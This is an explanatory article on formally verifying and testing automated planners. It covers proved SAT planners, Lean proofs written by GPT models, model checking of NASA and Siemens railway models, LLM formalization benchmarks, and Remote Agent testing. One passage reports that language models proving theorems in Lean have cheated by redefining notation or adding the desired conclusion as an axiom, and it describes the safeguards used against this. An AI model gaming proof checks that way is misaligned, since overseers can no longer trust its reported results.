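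The proof also does not cover the preprocessing of PDDL files. Preprocessing includes grounding, which replaces a general action such as "drive from ?a to ?b" with a separate action for every pair of places. A bug in preprocessing could remove a possible action before the problem reaches the verified part.

### False answers from a leading planner

Abdulaziz and Kurz compared their program with Madagascar, a leading planner of the same kind. They gave both programs' formulas to the same SAT solver, for horizons of 2 to 100 steps and for the computed limits. Madagascar had added incorrect interference rules, so its formula had no solution in at least 24 problems from variants of a rover domain and a printer domain, even though a plan existed within the horizon.

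A validator could not have revealed this bug, since every plan that Madagascar returned might have been valid. Finding the bug required a second program whose "no plan" answers people had reason to trust. A planner that keeps raising the horizon may recover from such an error by finding a longer plan, which wastes steps. But if the rover had to be home within 20 steps, a false "no plan" could lead its operators to give up on a trip that was possible.

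The verified program gave up speed and memory efficiency for reliability. It took about ten times as long as Madagascar to write its formulas, partly because it used balanced trees where Madagascar uses arrays. It also built each formula completely in memory, and it often ran out. With 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes per problem, the solver settled about 8,000 of the verified program's formulas and about 12,100 of Madagascar's. The gap was proportionally wider outside one domain, which supplied nearly two thirds of the 8,000. In all the other domains together, the solver settled about 2,900 of the verified program's formulas and about 6,800 of Madagascar's.

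Once a formula was finished, the solver usually handled the verified version faster. The slowdown therefore came from the many optimizations Abdulaziz and Kurz had left out, each of which would have needed its own proof, rather than from the proof itself.

### Plans with durations

*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends the approach to actions that take time. In one of its test problems, an agent has to repair three broken fuses in a dark cellar with one match. The match burns for 5 seconds, and each repair takes 2 seconds and needs light throughout. The agent has one free hand, so the three repairs take 6 seconds and the task is impossible, but a program has to prove this for infinitely many possible starting times.

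The verified program translates such a problem into timed automata, simple machines that move between a few locations and carry clocks they can reset and read. Each action gets its own automaton, which passes from inactive through starting, running and ending. A clock measures how long the action has been running. For a condition that must hold throughout an action, the translation adds a counter. For the rover, starting a drive would raise the counter for arm-stowed, and finishing the drive would lower it. Unstow-arm could only happen while the counter is at zero.

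The theorem for this translation states only that if the problem has a valid plan, the automata can reach a certain goal location. An existing model checker searches for a way to reach that location. If there is none, it produces a certificate, and if a verified checker confirms the certificate, no plan exists. The converse can fail because the automata test some numeric conditions only when an action starts and ends, so they may reach the goal in a way that no valid plan allows. This would be a serious flaw in a program meant to produce plans, but here it can only cause the program to fail to identify some unsolvable problems.

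In tests on 397 unsolvable problems, the verified system proved 75 unsolvable within half an hour each. Five unverified alternatives proved 146, 112, 106, 66 and 2. The verified system ran out of time or memory on most of the rest, and the largest domains had too many possible interleavings of actions for it to handle.

Proofs like these have taken a lot of work. The SAT-based planner has about 1,200 lines of program and 17,500 lines of proof, and the timed system has 43,000 lines in all. But the effort per line is falling quickly. Of those 43,000 lines, 15,800 belong to a later extension to numeric quantities, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 99% of that extension.

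### Why weights resist this kind of proof

We can state the same theorem about a trained network, that for every task the plan it returns is valid. The statement is precise because the weights define an exact mathematical function and validity has an exact definition. But we have none of the steps of a proof that would connect the two.

The proof about the SAT-based planner follows the structure of the program. The frame rules ensure that nothing changes without an action, and the proof uses this fact. Each translation has a job that can be stated in a sentence, and the proof shows that the translation does it. The induction also needs a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step, such as "the actions so far lead from the initial state to the state described by these variables".

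A language model that writes a plan also works in steps, one piece of text at a time. But nobody can write down the corresponding statement for its internal numbers. That would require knowing which numbers represent the position of the rover's arm, and showing that they do so correctly for every task and at every point in the plan. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the output, without dividing them into parts with separate jobs or recording what any part is for.

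Research into what happens inside networks could supply some of the explanations of a network's weights that a proof would need. But each explanation would have to hold for every input, so one that is right 99% of the time couldn't be used in the proof. Without such explanations, one can still calculate what a network does over ranges of inputs. This works for some small networks with a few numerical inputs, but a planning task can contain any number of objects.

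Another, simpler obstacle is that the theorem is often false. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one in six of Cheng and Ling's main sliding-puzzle trials, so no proof could show that it always succeeds. When a proof attempt uncovers a mistake in a conventional program, programmers can fix the faulty line. They can train a network further, but this may change its behavior on any input, and any proof they had would no longer apply.

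### Having the network write the program and its proof

Stein and colleagues avoided having to prove anything about the network. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write an ordinary program that solves every task in a domain, and then a proof that it does. The program has structure that the network's weights lack, and the model can also write an explanation of what each part is for.

Stein and colleagues started with a converter, a conventional Python program that turns a PDDL domain into definitions in Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Each object becomes a number, each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false, and each action becomes two functions, one for its preconditions and one for its effects. The language model has no part in the conversion, so it can't make its task easier by changing the rules of the domain. They give a written argument that the PDDL and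 Lean versions always agree, but Lean doesn't check that argument or the Python code.

The model then wrote a function, solve, that takes an initial state *s* and a goal *g* and returns a plan. The theorem to prove was, for every *s* and *g*:

*s* and *g* meet the domain constraints ⇒ solve(*s*, *g*) can be carried out from *s* and ends in a state that satisfies *g*

In the Spanner domain, a man walks a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where there are loose nuts. He can collect spanners along the way, but each works only once. The program has him pick up every usable spanner on his way to the gate, then tighten each nut with a different one. One constraint requires at least as many spanners as nuts, so he never runs out. Another rules out loops in the path, so the walk ends.

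For all 13 domains, the model produced a program that Lean accepted and that solved six small test tasks, with at most one round of corrections. When Stein and colleagues asked for a complete proof at once, allowing up to six corrections, the model succeeded in only seven domains. In the other six, it replied that the proof was too complex to give in one piece. They then let it write a sketch with some intermediate results still unproved. Lean checked the pieces one by one, so an error in one no longer meant rewriting them all. This worked for five of the six domains, after 11 to 45 exchanges with the model.

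The whole process took between 9 and 54 minutes per domain, except for Transport, where the model never completed a proof. The Transport program still solved every easy and medium competition task that Stein and colleagues tried, so it may well be complete.

Language models that write Lean have cheated, for example by changing the notation so that a theorem means something easier, or by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. Stein and colleagues rejected code that redefined notation, required the theorem to appear exactly as given, allowed only Lean's standard axioms, and rebuilt the finished proof from scratch with a separate checker. With these precautions, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its proof.

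### What people still supplied

People specified what the model had to prove. For each domain, they wrote the constraints, using existing task generators, sample tasks and descriptions as a guide. They also supplied invariants, which are facts that remain true whichever actions are taken, such as that every nut is either loose or tight. The model had to prove that each action preserves these invariants.

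The strategies also came from earlier work, in which language models had proposed them in pseudocode. Stein and colleagues checked them and corrected any errors before asking for a program. In every domain except Rovers, people had already shown by hand that an earlier Python program was complete. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can turn a good strategy into a proved program, but much weaker evidence that it could do the whole job in an unfamiliar domain.

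The theorem's usefulness also depends on the constraints. If they contradicted each other, the theorem would be worthless. If they are too narrow, the program may receive tasks that the theorem doesn't cover and give no warning. For example, given two nuts and one spanner, the Spanner program would return a plan that tightens one nut and leaves the other loose. A plan validator is therefore still worth running on a proved program's output, unless something else checks the constraints.

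Every task that meets the constraints must be solvable, so these programs never have to detect an unsolvable one. Stein and colleagues left out two domains because it was hard to specify which tasks are solvable. The theorem doesn't limit the length of a plan, so a program proved correct could still send the rover back and forth many times before taking its sample.

### Proving that a plan is the cheapest

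In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) used the same model to get a guarantee about cost. Their planner searches for a plan in each task, and the model writes only the heuristic that guides the search. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, A*, a standard search method, returns a lowest-cost plan. The heuristic must meet this condition in every state of every task, so testing can't establish it. Learned heuristics don't guarantee it either, because even those with statistical limits on their errors can sometimes overestimate.

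What makes a proof feasible is that two simple conditions are enough. The estimate *h* must be zero in every goal state, and for any action that costs *c* and leads from state *s* to *s*′,

*h*(*s*) ≤ *c* + *h*(*s*′)

Each action can then lower the estimate by no more than the action's cost, and the estimate is zero at the end of any plan. So the estimate at the start can't be more than the plan's total cost.

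For an elevator domain, the model's heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger on board, and one for each floor where the elevator still has to stop. If the elevator is on floor 1 and a passenger is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 3, the heuristic gives 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The shortest plan also has four steps: go up, let the passenger in, go up again, and let the passenger out.

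GPT-5.6 Sol found heuristics and proofs for all 13 domains, taking an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain. Using them, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks with a five-minute limit on each. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that has no machine-checked guarantee, solved 272. More than half of the difference came from the Spanner domain, and Scorpion solved more tasks in five others. Verified planners no longer have to be much slower than unverified ones. Without a useful heuristic, LeanPlan's search took only about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's.

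LeanPlan also guards against tasks that its theorem doesn't cover. The model had to write its domain assumptions as executable checks, and these had to accept every training task, so the assumptions couldn't contradict each other. The planner runs the checks before each search and doesn't use the heuristic on any task that fails them. Three of the test tasks failed. The checks also uncovered an error in a competition task, where a tile was marked as free although a robot was standing on it.

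LeanPlan's proofs don't cover "no plan" answers. The heuristic marks a state as hopeless by giving it the value 2⁴⁰, but the theorem shows only that any plan from that state costs at least 2⁴⁰. So when the search runs out of states, LeanPlan reports that it found no plan rather than that none exists.

In both projects, the guarantee applies to the program, not to the model that wrote it. An agent that chooses its own actions benefits from a proved planner only if it calls the planner and carries out the resulting plan. The proofs also take the PDDL model as given, so, like a plan validator, they can't reveal a missing precondition.

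## Checking the planner's model and data against the real requirements

Suppose someone deletes (arm-stowed) from the precondition of the rover's drive action. The validator will then accept the plan that drives home with the arm still out, which breaks the arm. No correctness proof for the validator or the planner will reveal the mistake, because both programs still work as intended.

To catch the error, engineers have to state the requirement separately from the actions. For the rover, it is that in every reachable state *s*,

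drive is applicable in *s* ⇒ (arm-stowed) is true in *s*

A model checker tests this by exhaustive search. It tries every applicable action in the initial state, then every applicable action in each of the resulting states, and so on, until it reaches a violation or runs out of new states. In the damaged model, it reaches the state in which the rover is at base with its arm out. Driving is applicable there, so the checker stops and reports that unstowing the arm and then driving leads to a violation. With the precondition restored, it goes through all eight states and finds no violation.

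A planner searches the same states but stops when it reaches the goal, so it may miss the bad sequence. The model checker ignores the goal and checks everything the domain model permits.

### Errors in a drilling rover's model

The same search can also uncover errors that nobody thought to look for. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues show this with a small model of a rover that drills, charges its battery and sends its results to a spacecraft overhead. They wrote a program that translates models for Aspen, a JPL planner, into the input language of the model checker Spin. Then they used Spin to try to prove that no sequence of actions ends with sending results. Any counterexample would be a plan that they could inspect.

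In the first counterexample, the rover sent its results before it had drilled anything, because the model did not require the data buffer to be full before sending. After Havelund and colleagues added that condition, Spin found no plan at all. The battery started with 75 units and could not go below 10. Drilling used 70 units and sending used 30, while charging added only 25, which would have left the battery at zero. They raised the starting charge to 85 and the battery's capacity from 100 to 110, and Spin produced a sensible plan. They then searched for a plan that sends results without drilling first and found none.

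The method was also tried on the model that Aspen used to command the Earth Observer 1 satellite. The model has about 7,300 lines and more than 100 activities, and its designers worried that one activity might read from the onboard recorder while another was writing to it. Spin examined 2.5 billion states in 8 hours on eight processors and found no such conflict. With the usual method, engineers read about 100 plans by hand. Spin's search didn't cover every possible state, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model prevents this conflict.

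### The Remote Agent's models

The Remote Agent, the software that controlled Deep Space 1, had a planner that used a model of the spacecraft's activities and resources. Its diagnosis program, Livingstone, used a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails, and compared the predicted behavior with the sensor readings.

Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes how researchers checked models of both kinds. For the planner, they translated a small model of a robot by hand, then looked for contradictory constraints and checked whether expected facts followed from the constraints. This revealed several flaws that testing had missed. SMV, the fastest of three model checkers, took 0.05 seconds. A toy model gives little evidence of whether the method would work for a real spacecraft, but *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based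 planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) reports that other researchers later applied model checking to the Remote Agent's own planner models.

For Livingstone, the researchers built an automatic translator that let engineers write their questions in Livingstone's own notation. Engineers could ask whether the temperature is always high when a heater is on, whether the system can reach every normal operating mode, and whether it can recover from a failure. The translator could also generate questions about the rules for changing modes. Each mode of a component has a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, go to that mode", and exactly one condition must hold at each step. If two hold at once, the component has to be in two modes at the same time, which is a contradiction.

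Developers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant for making rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, far too many to visit one by one, but SMV checked it in less than a minute. SMV represents a set of states as a logical formula and computes the formula for all their successors in one step. It needed few of these steps because every state was within three transitions of the start.

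Domain models are good candidates for model checking because they are already high-level formal descriptions, so engineers can often translate them without simplifying them first. Even so, the translation of Aspen's models dropped durations, decimal numbers and priorities, and the translation of the small robot model ignored timing. Pecheur points out that any result holds only if the checked model reflects the real design. If the model connects a heater to the wrong tank, the results may not apply to the real machine, even if the model checker works correctly.

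### Proved software on an unproved track

Railway engineers have the same problem on a larger scale. Since 1998, Siemens has developed train-control software with the B method. Engineers write an abstract model of the software, add detail in steps, prove that each step preserves the properties of the previous version, and generate code from the final version. The best-known result is the software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues) quotes a statement that this software had not malfunctioned since the line opened in 1998.

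The software is generic, so Siemens doesn't repeat the proof for every rail line. Each line's layout comes separately as data, in tables of tracks, switches, signals, electrical connections and possible routes. Siemens divides a line into sections, each with its own controller and tables.

No proof could hold for every table that someone might supply. Falampim, Le-Dang and colleagues, in *Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB*, give the slope of the track as a simple example. The algorithm that calculates a train's stopping distance is correct only if the slope is between −5% and +5%. The safety argument therefore has two parts:

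- **Proved once:** if the data have the stated properties, the software is correct.
- **Checked for every line:** the data have the stated properties.

For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with 16 stations on 17.2 kilometers of track, there were about 300 such properties. One was that every switch has exactly one default position. A section with 11 switches, numbered 0 to 10, had a table that gave position 1 to switches 3 and 7 and position 0 to all the others. The property to check was that this table is a function

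{0, 1, …, 10} → {0, 1, 2}

which means that every switch appears in it, with one of the three allowed values. If switch 7 were missing, the controller might act on a value that the proof had ruled out. Many other properties relate several tables to each other, and some are so long that a person can hardly read them.

Siemens first tried to verify these properties with Atelier B, the theorem prover it used for the software itself. But a theorem prover works by rewriting formulas, and many rewriting rules copy parts of the formula. When those parts contained tables with thousands of entries, the prover ran out of memory. For San Juan, engineers checked the remaining 80 properties by hand, partly with huge printed spreadsheets, which took about a person-month. They would have had to repeat the check whenever the track changed.

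### How ProB checks the tables

ProB is a model checker and constraint solver for the B language. It checks a property against known values instead of deriving it as a theorem. To check that every switch has an allowed default position, it looks for a switch that doesn't, which would be a counterexample. If it checks every switch and finds none, the property is true. When a property involves several variables, ProB uses the conditions on one to narrow the possible values of the others, much as fixing the rover's radio call at 10 left only 9 and 11 for its other tasks. The developers still had to add new data structures for large sets before ProB could handle San Juan's tables.

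Siemens tested ProB on data whose errors its own engineers had already found. In July 2008, it sent the San Juan models, 23,000 lines in 79 files, to the developers at the University of Düsseldorf without mentioning any errors. That December, ProB reported four errors. The developers first suspected a bug in ProB, but the errors were real and were exactly the ones Siemens had found by hand. The run took 17 minutes on a laptop. The agreement is good evidence that ProB works, although an error that both methods missed would not have shown up.

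Siemens then used ProB on other lines, including Line 1 in Paris, which carried up to 725,000 passengers a day and stayed open during its conversion to driverless trains. There too, a few minutes of computation replaced about a person-month of work. On a line in Algiers, ProB settled all 1,174 properties for each of the two sections and found 10 false in one and 12 in the other. Atelier B had failed to prove two properties in each section, and ProB found that one of them was false for both. The engineers could not tell from a failed proof whether the data were wrong or the prover was too weak, but they could use a counterexample to look for the error.

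Siemens then built a tool that prepares the files, runs ProB and writes a report, and made it part of the development process for its most safety-critical software. This cut the time for checking a project's data from two or three days to two or three hours. Specialists in the B method are now needed only when something goes wrong.

Siemens's competitor Alstom built a similar tool. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) reports that the tool checked up to 50,000 spreadsheet cells against up to 200 rules in about 10 minutes, for projects in Mexico, Toronto, São Paulo and Panama. Whoever writes a rule attaches an error message to it, so the report can identify the faulty item. The paper also says that ProB cut Siemens's checking time from about six months to minutes. For San Juan, the figure of one person-month is probably more reliable, since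 it comes from papers that Siemens employees helped write.

Siemens takes the tables from the finished program, not from the higher-level description used to generate it, so the check also catches mistakes introduced during generation. It can't catch mistakes made before the data was entered into a computer. Falampim and colleagues note that the data must also be correct for the actual track. If a surveyor records a slope of 6% as 4%, the tables still pass every test.

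ProB's answers don't depend on where the tables came from, so this technique works unchanged on data that a language model produced. The list of properties is much harder to reproduce. The Siemens engineers got theirs from the proof, because they had to write down each fact about the track that they needed to complete a step. Nobody has a comparable proof about a neural network that picks actions, so there is no such source for a list of what must be true of the world for the network to act safely.

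### Language models as authors

Language models now write many of the descriptions that planning specialists used to write. Some of their errors make a domain model too loose, and those are hard to notice. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* mentions a model with two forms for the location of a tray, "tray_at_kitchen" and a general "tray_at" that takes a location. A similar mix-up could be dangerous for the rover. Suppose the drive action forbids a fact called (arm-out), while unstow-arm only removes (arm-stowed). The drive action looks safe when read alone, but nothing ever makes (arm-out) true, so the rule never stops the rover from driving.

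In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models formalize planning tasks. They gave models a PDDL domain and a task description in ordinary language, and asked for a problem file with the objects, initial state and goal. Of GPT-4o's files, 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% matched the task described. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model that they had fine-tuned on this kind of task.

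Zuo and colleagues had to allow for different ways of writing the same task when deciding whether a file was right. Their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts and adds to the goal any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then looks for a pairing of the objects that makes the two graphs identical. If the description asks for a tower of three blocks without naming them, the program accepts any three.

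Many of the errors were in notation. The models kept adding object types to domains that had none, probably because their training data included typed versions. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, so the 24.8% figure understates how well GPT-4o understood the tasks.

Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three on about 60 tasks each, with up to two rounds of repair. The ranges cover prompts with and without a worked example:

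| Model | Files with the right meaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27–42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

Dantas and colleagues relied on the 2024 figures when they called specification the bottleneck for safe agents in 2026, and those figures are now badly out of date for tasks like these. But 60 tasks is a small sample, and a model that got one in 40 wrong would still pass them all about 22% of the time. Much of the test material also resembles PDDL written out in English more than the way people normally describe what they want.

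Tasks with durations and quantities remain harder to judge. On these tasks, 93% to 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed all the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because the comparison was strict and two different files can both be reasonable. Nobody knows how many of these files were wrong, and the automatic checks could not have revealed it.

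Goals in people's own wording are a better test. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planners to test video games. Most of the goals came from people with no experience of PDDL. Half could not be expressed in the domain, so the right answer was to refuse. Six models from 2025 were right 92% to 96% of the time. Each wrongly produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 impossible ones. These mistakes are more worrying than the others because a planner would then pursue something nobody had asked for. They were much more common with an early version of the prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

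In all these tests, the models received a correct domain model. Writing one is harder, and there is less evidence about how well models do it. Balyo and colleagues still rely on experts to write theirs. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether language models could fix faulty domain models, and one small open model scored a perfect 1 on two domains but 0.08 on another. Frontier models are probably much better at this, but an average over easy and hard domains would be a poor guide to how they would do on an unfamiliar one.

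### When formalization lowers accuracy

Formal checking can make the final answer less reliable if a language model translates the plan and goal into formal language. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a plan is valid, given the task and the plan in ordinary language. In one, a language model answered directly. In the other, the language model translated the plan into a system of states and transitions and the goal into a formula, and a model checker determined whether the plan was valid.

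GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time when it answered directly. With the model checker, it was right 95.9% of the time, excluding the 6.9% of cases in which the translation was unusable. Counting those as failures lowers its accuracy to about 89%. GPT-4o fell from 80% when answering directly to 52% with the model checker, again excluding unusable translations.

The model checker probably made no mistakes, but it could only check the translation it received. Some of GPT-5's translations passed even though they didn't fully reflect the plan, and a user who saw only "verified" would have trusted them too much. A translation still has an advantage over a direct answer because people can inspect and reuse it. In this study, GPT-5 had to write a new translation for every plan. If people instead check one domain model carefully and use it for thousands of plans, the risk of a bad translation arises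 only once, and an ordinary validator can check each plan against that model.

### Reading the model clause by clause

That careful check has to involve people, because only they know what they want. One practical method is for them to review the model one clause at a time, with each clause restated in plain words, such as "The rover can drive only if its arm is stowed." The rover's four actions have eight preconditions and five effects, so this takes a few minutes. A fixed template should produce the sentences, because if the language model that wrote a clause also explains it, the explanation may describe the intended rule instead of what the clause says.

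A reviewer who only reads the existing clauses can overlook a missing one, so the reviewer also has to go through the requirements and find the clause that enforces each one. If the drive action has lost its arm precondition, the reviewer will find no clause that enforces the requirement about the arm. A program can also help by deleting each precondition in turn and showing the reviewer a plan that becomes possible without it. If the plan is harmless, the precondition may be unnecessary.

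Rosa and colleagues suggest that the system explain its formal version to the user in conversation and revise it based on the user's replies. This would be most useful when the original description is vague, since the user may not have decided what should happen. Either way, checking the model takes more work as it grows. Few people could read 7,300 lines as carefully as 13 clauses, and a tired reviewer will approve clauses that merely look right.

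Formal notation can also mislead readers. Leuschel and colleagues describe a definition that adds two numbers, *sm*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y*. Most people would expect *sm*(1, 1) × 2 to be 4. Atelier B pastes in the text of the definition, which gives 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, while ProB gives 4. A reviewer could understand the definition and still be wrong about how the tool would evaluate it.

### A second specification

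Another way to find omissions is to have two people write the specification separately. A program can then search for a state in which one version allows an action and the other forbids it. If only one author forgot the arm precondition, the search finds a state in which the rover's arm is out and only that author's version lets it drive. Someone then has to decide which version is right, but that is much easier than noticing the omission without the search. If each author independently has a 5% chance of forgetting the precondition, the chance that both forget it is only 0.25%.

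Two specifications from the same language model offer less protection, because their errors are not independent. Pecheur makes a similar point about backup computers. Hardware fails through wear or damage, so a spare usually still works, but software fails because of design mistakes, which a copy shares. Two drafts from one language model may look quite different, but they come from the same training and usually the same prompt. If the model misreads a certain sentence in the same way 4% of the time, no number of further drafts will bring the rate of shared errors below 4%.

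Using a different language model helps less than one might hope. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, models from different companies made the same mistake of adding object types. Having a model criticize a draft also has limits. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write problem files and to judge them, then checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. It was right in 13 cases, barely better than chance, and it accepted three of the seven files that misrepresented the task. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, and a stronger one would presumably do better.

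Basing the second version on different evidence is safer. One author could work from the written requirements and another from the machine's manual or records of its past drives. Even then, both may leave out something that no document mentions, such as driving in the dark.

### Modeling an open world

People disagree about how far this approach can go. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems the kind of guarantees that engineers give for train-control software. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

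Later that year, Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A guarantee about the world can be no better than the model and measurements behind it. He argued that for many of the threats people fear most, no adequate model exists or is likely to exist soon. Proving that a new strand of DNA could never hurt anyone, for instance, would require an accurate model of the human body. He also pointed out that physical equipment changes over time, so someone would have to keep inspecting it for a guarantee to stay valid.

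Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model can give a range of possible outcomes instead of an exact prediction, and the proof can cover the whole range. If observations fall outside the range, the system can switch to a simpler and safer mode. This answers part of Dickson's objection, but the less we know, the wider the range has to be. As the range widens, fewer useful actions can be proved safe, and eventually the only provably safe action may be to do nothing.

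David Manheim, another defender of the approach, used self-driving cars as an example. There are rules for speed and distance under which a car provably never causes a collision, as long as its sensors and brakes work and a few other assumptions hold. Engineers can use such a proof to see which assumptions to test, which is easier than testing for safety in general, but the proof doesn't make the car safe by itself. Dickson's point still applies to the assumptions, and assuming that the sensors work is a very large one.

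The problem is much easier when people have built the environment themselves, as with railways. A train can only move along its rails, so a single number gives its position on a route. A switch has only a few positions. The operator decides which trains run, and fences and platform doors can keep most people off the track. If a slope is too steep for the proof, engineers can rebuild the track or change the algorithm. Even so, the San Juan proof needed about 300 properties for 17 kilometers of line.

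An agent that browses the web or answers email has no such advantages, because it deals with pages and people that nobody designed to fit a model. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for the open-ended harms that Dalrymple and colleagues most want to prevent. It is much weaker for agents that work mainly with databases, where the state is already stored as symbols in tables. A bank can model exactly how a refund changes its accounts, but it can't model whether the customer requesting the refund is telling the truth.

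## Testing a planner with too many inputs to try

Engineers have to rely on tests when a proof or an exhaustive search is infeasible, as the Remote Agent team did in the late 1990s. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that they would ideally have proved that the domain model only ever leads to plans that meet the requirements. They thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that almost certainly no method would work in general. So they ran the planner on a few hundred carefully chosen inputs and checked the results.

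### Plans made on board

The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 during the week of May 17 to 21, 1999. Operators gave it goals, such as photographing specific asteroids and running the ion engine for a set share of the time, and its planner turned them into a schedule. According to *Remote Agent Experiment*, a NASA report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, a plan had 15 to 25 activities and 90 to 134 constraints. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce one, using about a quarter of the onboard processor's capacity.

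The spacecraft waited in a safe idle state for its first plan. If a problem arose that the other onboard software couldn't repair, the Remote Agent dropped the plan, returned to an idle state and requested a new one. Nobody on the ground could correct a plan before the spacecraft carried it out.

The planner could fail by producing a plan that violated the requirements or by producing no plan within its time limit, which was typically one to four hours. Testing could not rule out the second failure, because the search can take exponentially long and some solvable tasks will always exceed the limit. The testers therefore wanted to show that the planner finished in time for all the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest.

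### Choosing a few hundred tests

Smith and colleagues described the planner's input with 20 parameters, including the starting time, the state of the camera, the number of asteroids to photograph and the time the spacecraft needed to turn. When a parameter had a huge number of possible values, an engineer who knew the domain model picked a few that seemed likely to cause trouble, or a low, a middle and a high one. Even with so few values, there were about 30 billion combinations, including impossible ones. The team could handle about ten tests per working day.

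They used a method called all-pairs testing, which chooses tests so that every value of each parameter occurs at least once with every value of each other parameter. Suppose the rover's planner has three inputs with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Location | Arm | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | base | stowed | full |
| 2 | base | out | low |
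| 3 | ridge | stowed | low |
| 4 | ridge | out | full |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. The reduction in tests is much greater with more parameters, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A few hundred tests can cover every pair in a system with 80 parameters or more.

Failures in all-pairs tests are hard to diagnose because each test differs from a normal input in many ways. Smith and colleagues therefore added a second set of tests, each changing a single value in an input known to work. If one of these failed, the changed value was responsible. When an all-pairs test with the same value also failed, they assumed the same cause and looked further only if the test still failed after the fix.

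The test suite had 126 all-pairs tests, 119 one-change tests and 22 tests of the planner's connections to other software. These add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give the total as 289, probably because they counted the last 22 twice. A full round took almost six work-weeks, of which running the tests took about half a day. More than half of the time went into updating the tests after changes to the domain model, the goals and the file formats.

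### A judge with its own requirements

A program checked whether each plan was correct by loading it into a database and testing whether it satisfied every one of a small set of requirements. The team wrote these requirements in formal logic, separately from the domain model, so that the program could also catch errors in the model. Spacecraft experts reviewed the requirements in English translation.

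The same program also converted the domain model's constraints into logic and checked the plan against them, much as a plan validator does. This second check could reveal bugs in the search. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements might have been incomplete or their English translations wrong.

The judge could identify a violated requirement but not the cause. Testers usually needed two or three days per round to review the incorrect plans. Cases with no plan took eight to ten days because the testers had to look for signs of trouble in the record of the search.

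### What the tests caught

Smith and colleagues counted the bugs by type and by how they came to light:

| Type of bug | One-change tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways | Share caught by the two test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Connections to other software | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Search program | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |

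Together, the two test sets caught 88% of the bugs in the first two rows but only about half of those in the last two. The testers had chosen inputs to exercise the domain model, and those inputs exercised the search program and its connections only as a side effect.

The all-pairs tests found only 25 bugs that the one-change tests had missed. Smith and colleagues infer that testing every combination of three values would add even fewer. This is plausible, but the table includes only bugs that somebody found, and a bug that appears only with three particular values is among the hardest to find.

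The 88% figure is probably too high for the same reason. Nayak and colleagues report that in early 1999, people working outside the formal tests found more planner problems, which led to 22 requests for changes. In most cases the planner was working as designed but couldn't find a plan in time. The table lists only one bug of this type from outside the two test sets, so most of these problems must be missing from it. If all 22 were additional bugs of the first two types, the share caught would fall to about 70%.

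### What the tests missed

One of the missed bugs depended on three values at once: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next session of navigation photographs, and the duration of the turn toward the first asteroid. Developers found it by luck while combining the planner with other software. The rover could have a similar problem if it has to warm up its motors and drive to a hilltop before a relay satellite passes. A slow warm-up, a long drive and an early satellite may be harmless alone or in pairs, but all three together leave too little time. All-pairs testing might include that combination, but only by chance.

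The testers generated their tests without analyzing the domain model, so they had no equation to show exactly which combinations of the three times were critical.

Other problems arose because the testers had assumed the wrong range of values. The longest turn in their tests took 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. Testing every combination of the chosen values would still have missed a problem that occurs only with longer turns.

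The tests were all variations on two planned scenarios, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. In March 1999, two months before the experiment, the managers of Deep Space 1 changed the goals, forbidding the Remote Agent to switch off the camera and limiting its use of the engine to about 12 hours instead of four days. The team squeezed the six-day scenario into two days. This removed the spare time between activities, so the planner had to undo and revise its choices much more often, and it sometimes ran out of time.

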